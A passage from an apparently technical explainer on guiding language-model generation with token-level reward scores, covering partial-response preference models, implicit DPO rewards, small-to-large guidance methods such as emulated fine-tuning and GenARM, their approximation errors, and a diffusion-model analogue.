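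The theorem doesn't establish what trained networks do, since the same parameters score both complete and partial responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this in preference models built on seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The preference models picked the better of two complete responses 84–94% of the time, but only 48–60% of the time when given just the first half of each, which for most of them was close to guessing. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the first half of a response doesn't determine how good the whole will be, but other training methods did much better on the same half-responses.

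Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, trains a separate scorer for partial text. It samples continuations from the base model, scores them with an ordinary preference model and fits the scorer to those scores. The scorer therefore depends on that base model, so a new base model requires new samples.

Rashid and colleagues' own method, PARGS, trains the preference model on the beginnings of the recorded responses, labelling the beginning of each preferred response as better than the equally long beginning of the rejected one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the gap between two scores gives the probability that a response with the first beginning beats one with the second. Rashid and colleagues compared PARGS with other methods on 100 prompts per task, using a separate preference model trained on complete responses as the judge. The table shows the average scores,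 which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Reddit summaries (GPT2-large) | Dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | UltraFeedback (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| DPO | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |
| PPO | 2.41 | – | – |

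PARGS had the highest average on every task among the methods that write a single response and leave the base model unchanged, though its lead over ARGS in dialogue is well within the margin of error. With GPT-4 as the judge, its summaries beat those of ARGS 73% of the time. Best-of-10 was clearly better on the other two tasks, but it uses more compute than PARGS when the preference model is small. It always adds nine times the compute of ordinary sampling. Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS, which scores ten candidates per token, adds 4.3 times that compute for the summaries and only 0.47 times for Llama-2-7B.

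PARGS still doesn't sample from the KL-penalised optimum. Rashid and colleagues prove that its rule combines two different optima, one for text of the current length and one for text a token shorter, and they accept this to keep the method fast enough to use. In the example with three responses, if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a response that starts with A beats BC only 34% of the time, because A usually leads to AC. PARGS would therefore start with A 34% of the time, even with unlimited comparisons from the base model, while the exact rule does so 70% of the time.

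Nikulkov's method keeps the usual loss on complete responses and adds two penalties. The first penalises the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the second penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. Both penalties are smallest when the score of unfinished text equals the expected final score. Accuracy on responses cut off halfway rose to between 58% and 89%, with the largest gains in the larger models, while accuracy on complete responses hardly changed. When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered afterwards.

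This training teaches the model to predict the average final score, which in the example pointed towards B. By Jensen's inequality the average never exceeds V, and the gap is widest where continuations differ most in quality and β is small. The average is also taken over the responses in the training data, not over the base model's continuations. Nikulkov tested the model inside PPO, where it also served as the value model, a network that predicts the final score from partial text. Without further training in that role, it reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%, with similar scores on validation prompts. PPO uses such predictions to reduce noise in its gradient, and the average is the right quantity for that purpose, so the result doesn't show how well the model would guide generation directly.

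### What a trained policy already contains

A policy trained to the KL-penalised optimum supplies the exact token scores without any sum over continuations. Rearranging the token rule gives

β log( q(t | s) / p(t | s) ) = V(s followed by t) − V(s).

The left-hand side is the policy's implicit reward for one token, and two language models can compute it directly. In the example, the optimum raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.70, a log-ratio of 0.34, and lowers the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.30, a log-ratio of −0.51. These log-ratios differ by 0.85, as do V(A) and V(B). DPO trains the policy towards this optimum, so a well-trained DPO policy should score partial text sensibly even though its training data compare only complete responses.

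Nikulkov's measurements support this. Implicit rewards trained with a DPO-style loss picked the better half-response 74–80% of the time. For the two smallest language models, they were more accurate than the new method, at 74% against 64% and 75% against 58%. But on complete responses, they were 6 to 11 percentage points less accurate than ordinary preference models at every size.

These token scores are of little use with the base model that the policy came from, because multiplying that model's probabilities by them just gives back the policy. They become useful when a developer applies them to a different base model.

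### Small guides for large models

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. At each token, the method samples from

large base model × (small tuned model / small base model),

rescaled to add up to one. Some papers call the same arithmetic proxy-tuning. Suppose that a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model gives a place instead of a year, but doesn't know which city. The large base model knows the facts, but puts some of its probability on the year. The small models' ratio removes the years, and the large model's knowledge picks the city.

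Mitchell and colleagues tested three families of models, with guides of about 7 billion parameters and base models of 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 dialogue prompts and 256 requests for explanations. On average, the guided large models closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a small tuned model and a large tuned one. Applying a large model's tuning to a small base model instead mostly improved helpfulness. Guiding a large model requires one pass through it and two through small models for each token. Sampling was up to 2.5 times faster when the small tuned model drafted several tokens at a time and the full combination checked them.

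Only one of the three families, Llama 2, had chat models trained on preferences. Developers had tuned the other guides to imitate conversations, so most of the evidence concerns transferring a style of answering rather than human preferences as such. The method still applies, because any tuned model is the penalised optimum for its own log-ratio.

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small models' log-ratio to choose among pieces of text that the large model samples. This works even for models that a developer can reach only through an interface. On AlpacaEval 2.0, guidance from small models such as Zephyr 7B raised the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The small models' own win rates were only about 10%, so a guide can evidently improve a model that writes much better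 than it does. Both large models had already been instruction-tuned, which may be why the gains were modest.

GenARM drops the small base model. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, train a language model π_r so that log π_r(y) itself serves as the score in the Bradley-Terry loss. The next token then comes from

base model × π_r^(1/β),

again rescaled, with one pass through each model. They report that GenARM matched DPO and beat earlier methods of guidance, and that a guide with 7 billion parameters could steer a base model with 70 billion. A developer can also combine several guides, for example one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and change their weights for each user. *PARM* and *UniARM* extend this: *PARM* (2025) replaces the separate guides with one whose parameters vary with the chosen weights, and *UniARM* (2026) pursues a single guide of the same kind.

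Xu and colleagues prove that log π_r can represent any set of scores, up to a constant for each prompt. The proof subtracts log Σ exp(r) from every score so that the exponentials sum to one. But the result applies to complete responses, and doesn't make token-by-token sampling exact. In the example, with both scaling constants at 1, the fitted guide gives AC, AD and BC probabilities of 0.017, 0.936 and 0.047, so it starts with A 95% of the time, compared with 70% under the exact rule. The guide's probability for A treats AC and AD as equally easy to reach, although the base model writes D only 10% of the time. The resulting policy has a higher expected score than the optimum, but moves further from the base model than the penalty was meant to allow.

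### When borrowed token scores are wrong

The same problem affects emulated fine-tuning. For a complete response, the log-ratio of a perfectly trained guide equals the score divided by β, up to a constant, whichever model wrote the response. For unfinished text, the log-ratio reflects V, which averages over the continuations of the guide's own base model, and a larger model may continue the same text quite differently. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling at each token only approximates the correct normalisation over whole responses.

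Suppose a guide has learned the exact optimum for the small base model in the example and now steers a larger one. The larger model also starts with A or B equally often, but it has a different probability of writing D after A. The guide still starts with A 70% of the time.

| Larger model's probability of D after A | Expected score without guidance | With the borrowed guide | With the exact rule |
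|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (same as the small model) | 0.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 3.05 | 3.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

When the larger model is better at finding D, guidance helps a lot but underrates A. When the larger model hardly ever writes D, the guide steers it to a beginning it can't finish well, and the result is worse than with no guidance, even though the guide scores every complete response correctly. This second case is probably less common when the guided model is more capable, but it could still arise if the two models have different habits. For example, the small model might often open with a joke and then explain it, while the large one does not.

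A token-level guide must also use the same token vocabulary as the model it steers. Methods that score only complete responses, such as best-of-N, avoid both restrictions. A developer can draw N responses from the large model and rank them by the small models' log-ratio, without needing a value for unfinished text.

Changing the strength of the guidance introduces a similar error, even for the guide's own base model. Doubling every log-ratio is not equivalent to halving β, because V also depends on β and gives more weight to the best continuations when β is smaller. In the example, doubling the log-ratios makes the policy start with A 85% of the time, but the true optimum at β = 0.5 does so 98% of the time. Token scores from a trained policy are therefore exact only for the base model and the penalty weight it was trained with.

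We can't tell from the experiments how much these errors matter. The 30% of the factual gain that Mitchell and colleagues' method missed could come from differences between the base models' continuations or from what a small model fails to learn in tuning. A fairer test would tune the large model on the small model's data with the same β and compare the two policies on the same prompts.

### Classifying and writing within one policy

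Even on complete responses, the guide's log-ratio may be a poor score. Swamy and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues (2024), found that implicit rewards classify new pairs less accurately than separate preference models do. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigate the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* When an implicit reward and a preference model start from the same network and learn from the same pairs, they differ only in how they compute the score. The preference model applies a final layer to its internal representation of the whole response, while the implicit reward adds up log-ratios over tokens.

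Razin and colleagues trained both kinds from six language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and measured their pairwise accuracy.

| Training data | Test pairs | Separate preference model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
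| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did as well or better when the subject changed, which the paper leaves unexplained.

They explain the weakness with wording by how each score changes during training. If the internal representations stay fixed, a training step raises a preference model's score for a new response when its representation is closer to the winner's than to the loser's, regardless of the words used. For an implicit reward, the step raises the probability of the winner's tokens, and since the probabilities at each position add up to one, other tokens must lose probability. If the winner starts with "Yes", a response that starts with "Certainly" can lose probability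 even though it means the same.

Razin and colleagues isolated this effect in a small experiment. They wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement. Both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the preference models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. They also prove that when responses are a single token and representations are fixed, an implicit reward can do no better than 50% on pairs of tokens absent from training.

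This is a serious concern for borrowed guidance, because a larger model will often express a good answer in words that the small model's training data didn't contain. The gains from emulated fine-tuning and weak-to-strong search show that borrowed guidance can still help. In both, the guide and the guided model had learned from similar kinds of text, and a guide that is wrong on some tokens can still be right on many others.

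Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them, so they reject the need to learn both as another possible explanation for the poor classification. They show that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ while multiplying the probability of a correct response by no more than exp(δ/β). With a margin of 5β, a correct answer that the base model writes once in a trillion attempts becomes at most about 150 times as likely, so the model would still almost never write it.

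They confirmed this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where checking a route is much easier than finding one. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate preference model. But when asked to write routes, the same policy produced no correct ones, even for the networks in its training data.

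This limits one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, the claim that judging is easier to learn than generating. Razin and colleagues accept that this difference in difficulty may explain why reinforcement learning yields better policies than DPO, but not why implicit rewards classify less well. They suggest that reliance on particular words may also contribute to DPO's weaker policies.

A policy can also write well even when its implicit reward ranks responses badly. In the running example, the base model writes R0, R1 and R2 with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and R2 is best. If training changes these to 0.35, 0.05 and 0.60, the log-ratios wrongly rank R0 above R1. Most pairs of different responses from the base model consist of R0 and R1, so the implicit reward ranks only 21% of such pairs correctly. The policy still beats the base model 75% of the time, because it usually writes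 R2. This helps to explain why the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had almost no correlation with the win rate in Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments on overoptimisation.

A developer should therefore not choose a guide for another model by the guide's own win rate. That policy would be a poor guide for a base model that often writes R0 and R1 but almost never R2, because it would push the model from R1 towards R0.

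### The same method for images

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A network predicts the noise to remove, and guidance can change this prediction much as it changes token probabilities. In classifier-free guidance, for example, developers make images follow a text prompt by running the network with and without the prompt and exaggerating the difference between the two predictions.

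Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, apply the same idea to preferences. At each step their method, PGD, uses

base prediction + w × (DPO-tuned prediction − base prediction).

A weight w of 1 gives the tuned model, and a larger weight amplifies the changes from tuning. The model can therefore be tuned lightly, which makes it less likely to overfit, and a larger weight can make up for the small effect. A variant, cPGD, trains one model on preferred images and another on rejected ones, then adds the weighted difference between their predictions to the base model's prediction.

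The experiments used two versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image model, and compared the results with images from the base model. The table gives win rates averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts.

| Method | Stable Diffusion XL | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| PGD | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| cPGD | 70.8% | 68.8% |

PGD outperformed DPO on the larger model but not on the smaller one. Other researchers had trained the DPO models with a much higher learning rate, and that difference may explain part of the gain on the larger model. The scorers are also imperfect. Several are themselves preference models, and PickScore was built from the same human choices that Jiang and colleagues used for training.

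The guides also worked on models other than their own base. Adding PGD to an existing DPO-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL raised its win rate against the original from 65.2% to 74.8%, and adding it to a version tuned with another method, MaPO, raised the rate from 60.8% to 73.6%. This is an easier test than guiding a model of a different size, because all these models come from the same original and should complete a half-finished image in similar ways. The guides had also learned from the same preference data as the models they improved.

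Scores rose with the guidance weight w up to about 6 and then fell, and Jiang and colleagues describe the images at high weights as less natural and eventually chaotic. Scores fell less for guides with less tuning. As with a token-level guide, a large w only approximates a lower penalty weight, because it multiplies scores that are correct only for w = 1. This approximation, errors in what the guide learned, or both could explain the decline, and distinguishing them would require a test with a known true reward.
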